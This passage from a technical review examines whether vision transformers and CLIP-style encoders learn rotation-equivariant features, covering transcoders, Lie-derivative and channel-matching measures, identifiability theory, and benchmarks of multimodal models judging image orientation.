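A transcoder replaces the computation of an MLP with sparse features, whereas an SAE only describes activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, the features of one layer can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers:

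ŷⱼ = Σ_{i≤j} zᵢ W(i → j)

Here zᵢ contains the sparse features computed at layer i, W(i → j) is a learned matrix, and ŷⱼ approximates the MLP output at layer j. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained these transcoders on two versions of CLIP and measured how well CLIP still classified images when the transcoders replaced its MLPs.

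For CLIP ViT-B/32 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy with one type of transcoder changed as follows when it processed all tokens:

| MLPs replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.4% |
| Layers 7 to 11 | 80.4% |
| Layers 3 to 11 | 75.4% |
| Layers 0 to 11 | 68.9% |

So replacing the first three MLPs as well caused a further loss of 6.5 points. On another dataset, the same type of transcoder reconstructed layer 0 almost perfectly when tested by itself, so the loss probably comes from small errors that build up through the network. When the transcoder processed only the token for the whole image, replacing every MLP caused no loss.

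The early layers can be easier to replace than this. With 16-pixel patches and a different sparsity rule, accuracy was 83.0% after replacing layers 3 to 11 and 83.1% after replacing all twelve layers, compared with 84.3% for the original model. The difficulty therefore depends on the patch size and the transcoder, and isn't evidence that early patch features are generally hard to describe sparsely.

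In ViT-B/16, the features of layer 0 contributed to the reconstructed MLP outputs at every later depth. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that edges and textures may persist through the network, but they did not check what the early features detect.

Cross-layer transcoders could still be useful for studying rotation. Their matrices stay the same from image to image, unlike the gradient estimates in the residual replacement model, so researchers could directly compare the weights between rotated pairs of features. However, these transcoders model only the MLPs. Attention combines the parts of a curve that lie in different patches, so researchers would still need to analyze the arrangement of those parts separately.

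### Colour contrast and high-low frequency features

The contrast features at the start of the L3#801 circuit suggest that ViTs share another of InceptionV1's early families. The study's definition of a colour feature also includes abrupt colour changes within a patch. But the team did not measure how these features respond as the boundary rotates or the hues change, so we do not know whether they vary in both orientation and hue, as InceptionV1's colour-contrast units do.

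*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* does not name any high-low frequency detectors in the three models it studies. It mentions features for low-frequency textures, but these respond to a texture, not to a boundary between fine detail and a smooth area. This is weak evidence that the models lack these detectors, because the team labelled only a sample of features and had no category for this pattern.

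Convolutional networks have these detectors at a depth that corresponds to around the fourth block of a twelve-block ViT. A direct test would use images with fine texture on one side of a boundary and a blurred version of it on the other, with the boundary rotated through the full 360°. The boundary should cut through patches in some images and follow the patch grid in others, since a detector like L0#5 might respond in only one case.

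## Does the whole representation transform predictably when the image is rotated?

A family of curve detectors includes only a few of a layer's units, so finding one does not show whether a single fixed map g′ describes how the whole layer responds to rotation. A 90° rotation is the easiest case because it moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel.

### What a quarter turn does to the tokens

If the rows and columns of a ViT-Base with a 14 × 14 grid of patches are numbered from 0 to 13, a clockwise quarter turn moves the patch in row i and column j to row j and column 13 − i. After four turns, the patch is back where it started. Because the grid has no central patch, the 196 patches form 49 cycles of four.

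The contents of each patch turn as well, so a vertical edge becomes a horizontal one. The map g′ therefore has to permute the tokens and change the numbers inside each one.

For the patch embedding, a suitable change always exists if the embedding loses no information. Write the pixels of a patch as a column p, so that its token is Ep, leaving out the constant bias. Let ρ be the matrix that rearranges the pixels to turn the patch by 90°, and let E⁺ be the pseudoinverse of E. Losing no information means that E⁺ recovers the pixels exactly, so E⁺E is the identity. Then

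E(ρp) = Eρ(E⁺E)p = (EρE⁺)(Ep) = R(Ep)

with R = EρE⁺. The matrix R depends on the weights but not on the image, so it predicts the new token for every possible patch. Position embeddings do not get in the way: one subtracts the old position's vector, applies R and adds the new position's vector.

This derivation works whatever the filters look like, whether they are Gabor filters, random weights, or filters that each copy a single pixel. The first layer of a ViT-B/16 or ViT-L/14 is therefore linearly equivariant to quarter turns whenever its embedding keeps all the pixel information, so finding this equivariance would not show that the network had learned anything about rotation.

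*Harmformer* (Karella, Harmanec and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of equivariance. A function is equivariant if, for each rotation, some linear map turns the output for the original input into the output for the rotated one. Under this definition, cutting an image into patches preserves equivariance, at least for quarter turns and an embedding that loses no information. The paper's argument that patching destroys a ViT's equivariance holds if a rotation may only reorder the tokens without changing their contents.

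An embedding that discards information can fail to meet even the loose definition. In ViT-B/32, at least 2,304 linearly independent pixel patterns produce a token of zeros. If d is one of these patterns, then Ed = 0, and two patches that differ only by d have the same token. If E(ρd) is not zero, their tokens differ after a quarter turn, so no function of the original token can predict both. R therefore exists only if every pattern that produces a zero token still does so after a quarter turn, which would almost never happen with random weights.

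Later layers are nonlinear, so a linear map R from their activations for upright images to those for rotated images may not exist. Even then, a matrix can fit a sample of images perfectly. A layer of ViT-Base has 196 × 768 = 150,528 patch activations, so an unrestricted R has about 22.7 billion entries. It can fit any sample of up to 150,528 images exactly, provided the upright images' activations are linearly independent. A meaningful test needs images that were not used for the fit, a restricted form of R, or both.

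### Restricting the map

A natural restriction is that R must permute the units. Rotating any filter in the layer then gives another filter in the layer, so every unit belongs to a feature family. Filters that copy single pixels also pass this test, because rotating the patch rearranges them. A permutation therefore shows that rotated copies exist, but tuning curves are needed to establish that the copies are oriented.

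In the residual stream, this restriction is too severe. If an orthogonal matrix Q changes the token's axes, R becomes QRQᵀ, which is usually no longer a permutation even though the network can compute the same function. Requiring R to be orthogonal avoids the problem, because QRQᵀ is then orthogonal too. For an invertible embedding, the condition is

ρᵀEᵀEρ = EᵀE

Rotating two patches by the same angle must not change the distance between their tokens. This is simple to check on published weights. Random weights should serve as the baseline, because a random embedding comes closer to meeting this condition as the number of token dimensions grows relative to the number of pixel values in the patch.

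### Which parts of a ViT break the symmetry

Transformers with built-in rotation equivariance are useful here because their designers had to find every component that could spoil it. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, changed the following parts to make a ViT exactly equivariant to quarter turns:

| Part of a standard ViT | How it can break the symmetry | Change in the equivariant version |
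|---|---|---|
| Patch embedding | Filters need not have rotated copies | Every filter comes in four orientations |
| Query, key and value maps | They can treat the copies differently | Weights depend only on the relative angle between copies |
| Position embedding | A patch gets a different vector after the turn | The four positions in a cycle share one vector |
| LayerNorm | Each entry has its own gain and offset | All copies of a feature share them |

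They also had to change the layers that reduce or increase resolution, which some newer transformers have but the original ViT does not.

The table omits the attention operation itself. As Karella and colleagues point out, reordering its input tokens reorders its output tokens in the same way. The learned weights around it can prevent the representation from transforming predictably under rotation. A standard ViT doesn't constrain these weights, but training could still bring them close to the symmetric form, so we need to measure trained networks.

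### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how a network responds to an extremely small rotation. Let Tₜ rotate the image by an angle t, and let T′ₜ be the change that this rotation should cause in the output. The procedure is to rotate the image, run the network, undo the expected change in the output, and see how fast the result drifts as t moves away from zero:

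Lf(x) = d/dt [T′₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the bracket does not depend on t and the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error averages the squared length of the derivative over images and divides it by the number of outputs K:

LEE(f) = average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖² / K

Suppose a classifier gives two classes the probabilities 0.80 and 0.20. After the image is rotated by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, it gives 0.798 and 0.202. The probabilities should stay the same under rotation, so the output doesn't need to be rotated back before the comparison. Their rates of change are −0.2 and 0.2 per radian, and this image contributes the mean of their squares, (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04, to the error.

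As in this example, the main comparison uses class probabilities. For a whole model, the score therefore measures invariance.

Gruver and colleagues evaluated 410 image classifiers. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower translation equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from ViTs or MLP-Mixers, and some trained transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. The trend was similar for rotation and shearing.

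Part of the link with accuracy may come from confidence. For two classes, a probability p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of its log-odds. This factor is 0.16 at p = 0.8 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the same drift in the log-odds would give the more confident model a squared error about 260 times smaller. The team also checked translation by counting how often a model's top prediction changed after a shift of 10 pixels, and found a similar trend. But that measure also favours accurate models, because two correct answers always agree.

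The other limitation is that the test covers only tiny rotations of ordinary photographs. For an output that should stay the same, the effect of a larger rotation α is

f(T_αx) − f(x) = ∫₀^α (Lf)(Tₜx) dt

The integral covers all the intermediate rotations of the image, but an average over upright photographs gives the derivative only at zero rotation. A classifier could therefore be very stable when a photograph tilts by half a degree and still fail when the photograph is turned on its side.

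### Errors layer by layer

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which lets the team divide the error among the layers. If a layer h feeds the rest of the network f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x)

The first term of the sum is the error that f adds. The second is the error from h multiplied by df, the matrix of f's derivatives, which can amplify or shrink it. Errors from different layers can cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the error of the whole network.

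In ViTs, the patch embedding contributed the most to the error under translation, and the rest was spread fairly evenly over LayerNorm, attention and the MLPs. Gruver and colleagues attribute much of the error to aliasing, in which a coarse grid of samples makes a fine pattern look like a coarser one.

Each entry of the patch token, taken across the image, forms a 14 × 14 map, which can represent waves of at most 7 cycles per image. A pattern with 10 cycles gives the same samples as one with 10 − 14 = −4 cycles, where the minus sign means that the pattern moves in the opposite direction. If the image moves two pixels to the right, the 4-cycle pattern in the map appears to move five pixels to the left. The token as a whole may still contain all the pixels, but the maps of its individual entries don't move with the image.

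In a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation as for translation. The team takes this as evidence that aliasing is a general cause. But to divide the error among layers, they have to specify how every hidden layer should respond to a rotation, and their example code rotates each feature map without reordering the channels. This method would record an error if a rotation moved activity from one curve detector to the next, so the breakdown cannot show whether a layer contains rotated families.

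### Matching feature maps after an exact turn

A measure by Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, does allow one channel to take over from another. For a channel c and a rotation g, it compares the channel's map for the rotated image with the rotated maps of all channels for the original image, and keeps the best match:

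score(c, g) = max over c′ of corr(f(gx)_c , g[f(x)_c′])

Here corr is the Pearson correlation over the positions in the map. Suppose the layer has four edge detectors, facing left, up, right and down. After a clockwise quarter turn, the map of the upward detector should match the turned map of the leftward one. If its correlations with the four turned maps are 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, the equivariance score is 0.9. The invariance score compares the upward detector only with itself, so it is 0.1. (As printed, the invariance formula does not turn the map. The paper's check with perfectly round filters, which score as invariant, makes sense only if it does.)

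This comparison works only at 90°, 180° and 270°, because rotations by other angles don't map the grid onto itself. At 45°, for example, most pixels land between grid points, so software has to interpolate their values. *REViT-v2* (2026) presents a transformer with built-in rotation symmetry and reports errors at such angles from the first layer onward, even with random weights. It attributes these errors to interpolation.

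Bruintjes and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (EfficientNet-B6 and B7, ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3), one ViT and one MLP-Mixer on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Before the final pooling step, which averages over positions, the ViT and the Mixer were less equivariant to rotation than the convolutional networks. After pooling, the ViT was the most equivariant of all six.

In the early part of every network, including the ViT, the equivariance scores were higher than the invariance scores, as one would expect if separate channels detected the same pattern at different rotations. This is some evidence for feature families outside convolutional networks, but the scores cover only quarter turns, and a layer with only horizontal and vertical detectors could score perfectly.

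Choosing the best of many channels also raises the score by chance. If the maps were independent noise, the best of 768 correlations on a 14 × 14 grid would average about 0.22. For ResNeXt-101, the average would be about 0.05 in the first stage, which has large maps and 256 channels, and about 0.49 in the last, which has 7 × 7 maps and 2,048 channels. Averaging the correlations over images before choosing a channel would reduce these numbers. Chance alone would give the ViT higher scores in early layers and ResNeXt-101 higher scores in late ones, so it does not explain why the convolutional networks did better early on.

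The choice of axes could explain part of it. Suppose a horizontal and a vertical line detector, f₁ and f₂, swap places under a quarter turn. Each matches the other perfectly, so the average score is 1. If the network instead stores the same information as f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, the sum matches itself perfectly, but the difference changes sign. The difference then has a correlation of −1 with itself and about 0 with the sum, if the two detectors vary equally. The average score drops to 0.5, although the representation is just as equivariant. This effect may make the ViT's scores too low where its feature maps come from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

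### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Gruver and colleagues | Bruintjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | Class probabilities | Feature maps in the middle of the network |
| Size of rotation | Infinitesimal | 90°, 180° and 270° |
| Models | 410 | 6 |
| Result | No significant difference at equal accuracy | Convolutional networks ahead before pooling, the ViT ahead after it |

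The two studies mostly agree when the same layers are compared. Both find that a trained ViT can match or exceed convolutional networks in equivariance near the output. Convolutional networks have the advantage in the middle layers, where Gruver and colleagues did not make the same comparison. Bruintjes and colleagues also found that ResNeXt-101 and Inception-V3 had the most rotation equivariance before pooling but the least at the output.

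The choice of transformations also affects the comparison, especially for translation. Bruintjes and colleagues averaged over diagonal shifts of 1 to 32 pixels. With 16-pixel patches, only the shifts of 16 and 32 pixels move the image by a whole number of patches. The early feature maps of a convolutional network have a much finer grid, so the translation test favours convolutional networks. Quarter turns don't have this problem because they map a square patch grid exactly onto itself.

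Testing a single ViT cannot show whether a result comes from its architecture or its training. Gruver and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, and found that better data augmentation, or pretraining on far more images, reduced the translation error about as much as changing the architecture for that purpose. Larger models had lower errors in their study, whereas Bruintjes and colleagues found less translation equivariance in the middle layers of wider convolutional networks. Width did not affect invariance at the output of those networks, so the layer measured may explain this difference too.

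### Invariance that appears only at the end

Gruver and colleagues also tested how well a transformer can learn rotation from examples. They fine-tuned a ViT that had been pretrained as a masked autoencoder, using 100 passes through rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits rotated by random angles up to 360°. The transformer's error on new digits was 1.14%. Six networks with built-in rotation symmetry had errors between 0.68% and 2.28%, four of them higher than the transformer's.

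This is good evidence that a ViT can learn to give the right label at any angle when its training data contain all angles. But the model had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, and the error rate measures only its final answers, not whether its hidden layers are equivariant. The result also does not show that a ViT trained on upright photographs would behave this way.

A network can in fact be invariant without equivariant layers, as Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, proved. For instance, a hidden layer could store the angle of an object in some irregular code that the last layer ignores. To measure this, they average a distance m over images x and rotations g:

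deviation = average of m(f(gx), g f̂(x))

For a hidden layer, f̂(x) is f(x), and g rotates the feature maps. For an output that should be invariant, g does nothing and f̂(x) is the average output over all rotations of the image.

Ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated MNIST with random rotations reached more than 98% accuracy. During training, the final features and the class probabilities became more invariant, but the hidden layers did not become more equivariant. However, the equivariance measure rotated each channel and compared it only with itself, so it would have missed rotated feature families spread across channels in these layers.

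An experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues doesn't have that weakness and supports the same conclusion. They trained a small convolutional network on upright digits, on digits rotated by multiples of 90°, and on a task that required naming both the digit and its rotation. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all three cases, except in the last part of the network. The early and middle layers were also much more equivariant than invariant, even when the network had seen only upright digits.

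A network can also score high on invariance because its output barely depends on the image. Kvinge and colleagues found that an untrained network's class probabilities were more invariant than those of trained networks, probably because it gives similar outputs for every image. Any invariance score for a ViT therefore needs to be read alongside its accuracy or the distance between its representations of unrelated images.

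### Measurements on newer models

The two main studies are three to four years old and do not cover DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP. Existing measurements on newer encoders address narrower questions.

Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, rotated images by 90°, rotated DINOv2's feature grid back, and used a linear readout to divide the image into labelled regions. The average overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Rotating the grid back returns the tokens to their original positions, so their contents must have changed in a way that affects the readout.

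They also fine-tuned a version of the model without position information, and its score fell just as far, from 0.757 to 0.436. In that version, a quarter turn of a square grid only permutes the tokens and rotates the pixels within each patch. Attention passes the permutation through unchanged, so the fall must come from the patches' contents. Position embeddings therefore can't be the main reason this kind of model responds differently to a rotated image. The result does not rule out equivariance in the broader sense, because some fixed matrix R might convert the rotated features into a form the readout could use.

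Pawlowsky and colleagues found a lot of position information in DINOv2. On images of materials with no preferred direction, a linear readout of the features predicted a patch's place in the image with an R² of 0.8 or more. MAE and DINOv3 had similar positional biases, while CLIP and the supervised models had much weaker ones. A representation that includes a patch's horizontal and vertical position can't be invariant to rotation, but rotating the image just multiplies that pair of values by a 2 × 2 rotation matrix.

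*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the overall feature vector of an image with that of its rotated copy. The cosine similarity falls as the angle grows in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, most steeply in DINOv2, so none of them is fully invariant to rotation. This is not evidence against equivariance, because features can change a lot and still change predictably. For example, the vector formed by an image's horizontal and vertical brightness gradients turns with the image, so after a quarter turn its cosine similarity with the original is 0, but it is still perfectly predictable. The ranking of the encoders also depends on how similar each one's feature vectors are for unrelated images.

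Another approach is to predict the angle of rotation from the features of the original and rotated images. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025) reports a score of only 0.238 for iBOT, a ViT-L/16 trained without labels. Further training designed to preserve such information raised the score to 0.937, so the architecture did not cause the low score. *IRIS* recovered the angle of gratings almost perfectly from every model and depth it tested, which suggests that orientation is much easier to recover from simple stripes than from whole photographs. Neither test establishes equivariance, because the angle can be recoverable even if rotation changes the features differently for every image.

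### When equivariant outputs imply equivariant layers

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, prove that if a network's output is exactly equivariant, its hidden layers must be equivariant too, provided the network is identifiable. This means that two sets of weights compute the same function only if they differ by a trivial relabelling, such as swapping two neurons along with all their connections. Superfluous neurons would violate this condition, so the theorem first allows for their removal.

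A small network shows how the proof works. Let

f(x) = W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁x))

where σ acts on each neuron separately. Suppose f gives the same output for an image x and its rotated copy ρx. Replacing W₁ by W₁ρ then leaves the function unchanged, because

W₃σ(W₂σ(W₁ρx)) = f(ρx) = f(x)

The two sets of weights compute the same function, so by identifiability they differ only by a reordering of the neurons. Let P₁ and P₂ be the permutations of the two hidden layers. Then

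W₁ρ = P₁W₁

W₂P₁ = P₂W₂

The top equation means that rotating any filter in the first layer gives another filter in that layer, so the filters form a complete feature family for this rotation. The bottom equation means that the weight between two neurons equals the weight between their rotated counterparts. Olah and colleagues found this rule for curve detectors in InceptionV1. Under these conditions, rotated families and rotating weights both follow from how the whole network behaves.

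Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR-10, using mirror images instead of rotations. For the second half of training, they penalised outputs that did not respect the mirror symmetry. When the first hidden layer used the tanh function, its 64 filters were mostly symmetric or came in mirror-image pairs, sometimes with the sign reversed. In a network with an attention layer, two of the eight attention heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored.

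The theorem does not settle the question for ordinary image classifiers, mainly because it assumes that the output is exactly equivariant for every input, and theirs is not. Training on upright photographs does not require a classifier to treat an upside-down dog like an upright one. The theorem also has no version for networks that are only roughly equivariant. Classifiers come closer to meeting the assumption for mirroring, because they are often trained on mirrored photographs.

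Identifiability is also unproven for the parts that make up a ViT. It remains an open problem for deep networks with ReLU and for attention with a softmax, and the theory does not cover skip connections, which create the residual stream. GELU, the nonlinearity in most ViTs, causes a specific difficulty because it satisfies

σ(x) − σ(−x) = x

Two neurons with opposite weights can therefore pass a signal through the layer as if there were no nonlinearity. The layer can then be equivariant without permuting its neurons. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks with GELU learned many pairs of filters with opposite signs, especially when trained to reproduce the image.

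Even where the theorem applies, it does not determine the permutations. If every first-layer filter were rotationally symmetric, rotation would leave each one unchanged, so P₁ would be the identity and the network would satisfy the theorem without any oriented units.

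## CLIP-style encoders and multimodal language models

The CLIP models in the experiments so far all used vision transformers to encode images. OpenAI, which introduced CLIP in 2021, also trained versions with convolutional image encoders, and developers have since connected CLIP-style encoders to language models. Results for one of these designs may not hold for the others.

CLIP's image encoder is either a ResNet or a vision transformer, and both learn from the same kind of captioned images. A multimodal language model usually takes the patch tokens from such an encoder, converts them to the width of its own tokens with a small network, and processes them together with the words of a question. Some multimodal models have no separate encoder and use a linear map to turn raw patches directly into tokens for the language model.

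### Early vision in the convolutional models

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concentrated on RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. In its last convolutional layer, they found neurons that respond to one concept in several forms, such as photographs of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and the written word "spider". They classified 50 neurons from that layer and found 76% interpretable, but this figure does not describe early vision. They also report that late neurons for letter sequences such as "-ing" still respond when the text is rotated.

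The main public resource on the early layers is OpenAI's online catalogue, Microscope, which has feature visualisations for every neuron in RN50x4. These can suggest which neurons form a rotated family, but confirming it would take tuning curves like those that Cammarata and colleagues measured in InceptionV1.

The first layer of CLIP's ResNets is also a poor place to look for Gabor filters. In OpenAI's released code, these networks begin with three 3 × 3 convolutions instead of the usual single 7 × 7 convolution. A 3 × 3 filter has only nine weights per colour, too few for several stripes under an envelope. A Gabor-like response would have to come from the three layers together, which cover a patch 11 pixels wide.

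Rotated families in RN50x4 would show that training on captions can produce them in a convolutional network, but not that a ViT learns them too, because a ViT lacks convolution's sliding window. OpenAI trained its convolutional and transformer encoders on the same 400 million captioned images, so running the same tuning tests on both would be a good way to isolate the effect of architecture.

### Do captions remove orientation?

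Captions seldom mention the angle of a photograph, so a model that learns from them might discard orientation in its late layers. CLIP's loss function shows how this could happen. Let u be the final vector for an image, v the vector for its caption and vⱼ the vectors for all captions in the training batch. The image side of the loss is

L = −log [exp(u·v/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·vⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a learned constant. The image affects the loss only through u. If an upright photograph and a tilted copy have the same caption, the same u is best for both, so training favours a final vector that ignores the tilt.

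This pressure is probably weak, because most photographs are upright and the model rarely receives the tilted copy. It also acts directly on u, which a ViT-based CLIP model computes from its extra token. Multimodal language models such as LLaVA instead use the patch tokens, which the loss affects only indirectly.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* provides some support for the idea, because rotation changed the overall feature vector most in DINOv2, which learns without text. But the researchers computed this vector differently across the four encoders. For Qwen2.5-VL they averaged all the patch tokens, and the average stays the same if rotation only moves tokens to new positions. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 is fairer because both vectors come from the extra token, although the two models also learned from different images.

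The late decline in orientation structure that *IRIS* found in OpenCLIP also occurred in DeiT III, which is trained on labels rather than captions. Labels do not include angles either, so the decline may result from any training task that rewards identifying what is in the image.

### Local and global features in CLIP

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, used SAEs trained on the final layer of three CLIP ViTs to test whether that layer keeps only the general meaning of an image, which would make it a poor source of detail for a language model. They separated features that depend on the content of a particular patch from those that depend on the wider image.

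To do so, they cut two overlapping crops from an image, with the second shifted by exactly one patch to the right and one down. The patches in the overlap contain identical pixels in both crops, but their surroundings and position embeddings differ. For each SAE feature, the team compared its two activation maps over the overlap, using the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that activation has to move to turn one map into the other. They divided this by the diagonal of the overlap and averaged over five images:

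CDS = average of EMD(M₁, M₂) / [(p − 1)√2]

Here CDS is the contextual dependency score, M₁ and M₂ are the two maps, each scaled to sum to one, and p is the number of patches along one side of the image. The team called features local if their score was below a threshold, which was 0.14 for ViT-B/16. With p = 14, a score below this threshold means the activation moves by less than about 2.6 patches on average.

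By this measure, 68 to 85% of the features were local. Ro and colleagues then removed either the local or the global features and trained linear readouts on what remained:

| CLIP model | Removed | Correct ImageNet labels | Overlap with correct image regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 74.8% | 25.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Global features | 75.5% | 26.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Local features | 64.9% | 11.7% |
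| ViT-L/14, larger images | Nothing | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Global features | 82.1% | 24.0% |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | Local features | 82.9% | 15.5% |

Performance at dividing an image into regions dropped sharply when the local features were removed, so the last layer of CLIP does retain detail about individual patches. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between local and global features, because the local group is at least twice as large in every model. Removing the same number of features from each group would be fairer.

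A "local" feature can still be high-level. For example, a feature for a dog's face counts as local if it stays on the face when the crop shifts. The study therefore shows that CLIP's last layer contains spatial detail, but not whether that detail includes edges or curves at particular angles.

The same score could help in the early layers. A detector for an edge inside one patch should score close to zero, since the shift leaves the patch's pixels unchanged. A detector that joins edges across patches might score higher near the border of a crop. Because the shift always covers a whole patch, the score would not show whether the detector also works when the edge falls elsewhere inside the patch.

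Ro and colleagues also found that global features are most active in outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large values. Earlier research found that such tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. A search for oriented features should therefore examine outlier tokens separately, since an edge response missing there may not be missing in the rest of the image.

### Asking a model which way up an image is

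Multimodal language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can ask them about rotation in words. *RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses 350 photographs whose correct orientation people can recognise. It crops the images to squares, so that the shape of the frame doesn't reveal the rotation, and rotates each by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° counter-clockwise. The model must choose the angle from four options, whose order changes between questions.

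The results below are for the harder set of 50 photographs, without instructions to reason step by step:

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

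All six models, which date from 2024 and 2025, nearly always recognised upright images. Several usually recognised upside-down images, but none was reliable on images turned sideways. Newer models may do better.

If a model can tell that an image is on its side but guesses the direction, its scores at 90° and 270° will add up to 100%, whichever direction it prefers. For example, if it answers 90° in 60% of cases, it will score 60% at 90° and 40% at 270°. The sums for GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are 100%, 93% and 90%, close to what this kind of guessing would produce.

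A simpler test supports this explanation for GPT-4o. When Niu and colleagues showed it only sideways images and asked for the direction, it identified 248 of 300 counter-clockwise rotations but only 41 of 300 clockwise ones. That is 48% correct overall, no better than a coin toss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 49% with an even stronger preference for "counter-clockwise". (The paper also says that GPT-4o mistook 459 of 900 images at 90° for 270°, but its accuracy table leaves room for at most 387 errors at that angle.)

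GPT-5 fits the explanation less well. It identified the direction correctly for 78 of 100 sideways images, so it has some information about direction. Niu and colleagues found that in the four-way test it often classified sideways images as upright or upside-down.

Models may confuse 90° and 270° rotations partly because the two rotated images differ by a half-turn, which leaves the angle of every line unchanged. A vertical line detector therefore responds to the same lines in both images, though in different places. To tell the images apart, a model must use the layout of the scene, such as which side the sky is on, or detectors that distinguish the bright side of an edge from the dark side.

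Qwen2.5-VL-7B roughly follows this pattern. Niu and colleagues note that it tends to answer 0° for both upright and upside-down images and 90° for both sideways positions. But line angles cannot explain GPT-4o's results, because it recognised most upside-down images, and a half turn leaves line angles unchanged.

Extra information such as captions and depth maps did not consistently improve results. Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down images rose to about 80%, but its scores at 90° and 270° kept moving in opposite directions, as if the model were switching its default answer between the two.

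They had more success with voting. They rotated each image by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and ran the model on every version. They then subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took the most common result. For example, an image at 270° becomes upright after another 90°. If the model outputs 0° for that version, subtracting 90° gives −90°, or 270°. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270° from 21% to 86%. The method relies on the model's ability to recognize upright images and does not show that it can interpret sideways ones.

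When the angle could be any whole number of degrees, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers were off by 89° on average and GPT-4o's by 61°. Always giving the same answer would produce an average error of 90°, so Qwen's answers contained almost no information about the angle.

### Related tests from 2026

The main task in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* was to decide whether rotating one image could produce another. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the true matches among photographs, 85% among sketches of objects and 70% among handwritten characters from 50 scripts. The characters were rotated by at most 90°. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified only 2% of the true character matches because it answered "no" to almost everything.

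The researchers conclude that models rely on recognising familiar objects, although line drawings consist almost entirely of edges and might be expected to suit a model with good edge and curve detectors. In their photograph test, the wrong pairs came from two different images, so a model could often succeed by checking whether both showed the same dog. With unfamiliar characters, it had to compare the shapes.

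*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested whether models can predict the result of a rotation they have not seen. Many could read a piece of text both in its original position and after rotation, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when they received only the original and had to predict how it would read after rotation. Recognising a rotated pattern is therefore a separate ability from predicting one, and only recognition is closely related to the filters in an image encoder.

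### Where the information is lost

A multimodal model may answer a question about rotation wrongly because the encoder does not represent the angle, the connecting network removes it, or the language model fails to use it or express it correctly. *RotBench* includes an example of a language model mistake by GPT-4o. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o accepted that an image had been turned 90° counter-clockwise but rejected 270° clockwise, which is the same rotation.

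A network could have excellent Gabor filters and a correct family of oriented features and still fail *RotBench*. An edge detector responds to an edge's angle relative to the image frame. To detect that a photograph is sideways, the network must also have learned that tree trunks usually stand upright and horizons lie flat.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested the encoder separately in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* by training linear models to predict the angle from image features. The encoders came from two LLaVA models that use CLIP, one LLaVA model that uses SigLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One linear model predicted the sine of the angle and another the cosine, which avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. The average error was below 3° in every test. But when the full models were asked for the angle in 180 rotated versions of a dog photograph, the LLaVA model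 with SigLIP answered 90° 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 142 times.

This is evidence that the encoders keep information about the rotation angle, but the test was easy. For each base image, Gopinath and colleagues trained and tested on rotations of that image in 1° steps, using a random 80% for training. About 96% of the test images therefore had a training image only 1° away. For SigLIP, the linear model had nearly 3.4 million feature values per image and only 144 training images, so it could learn how one photograph changes as it rotates without learning anything general about rotation.

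One of their own results also supports this. Predictions for a rotated object on a fixed background became nearly random once the background was rotated too. A stricter test would predict angles for photographs absent from training and compare the encoder with raw pixels and with an untrained encoder. The whole-photograph sets may also omit the hardest case, distinguishing 90° from 270°, because 180 steps of 1° span only half a circle.

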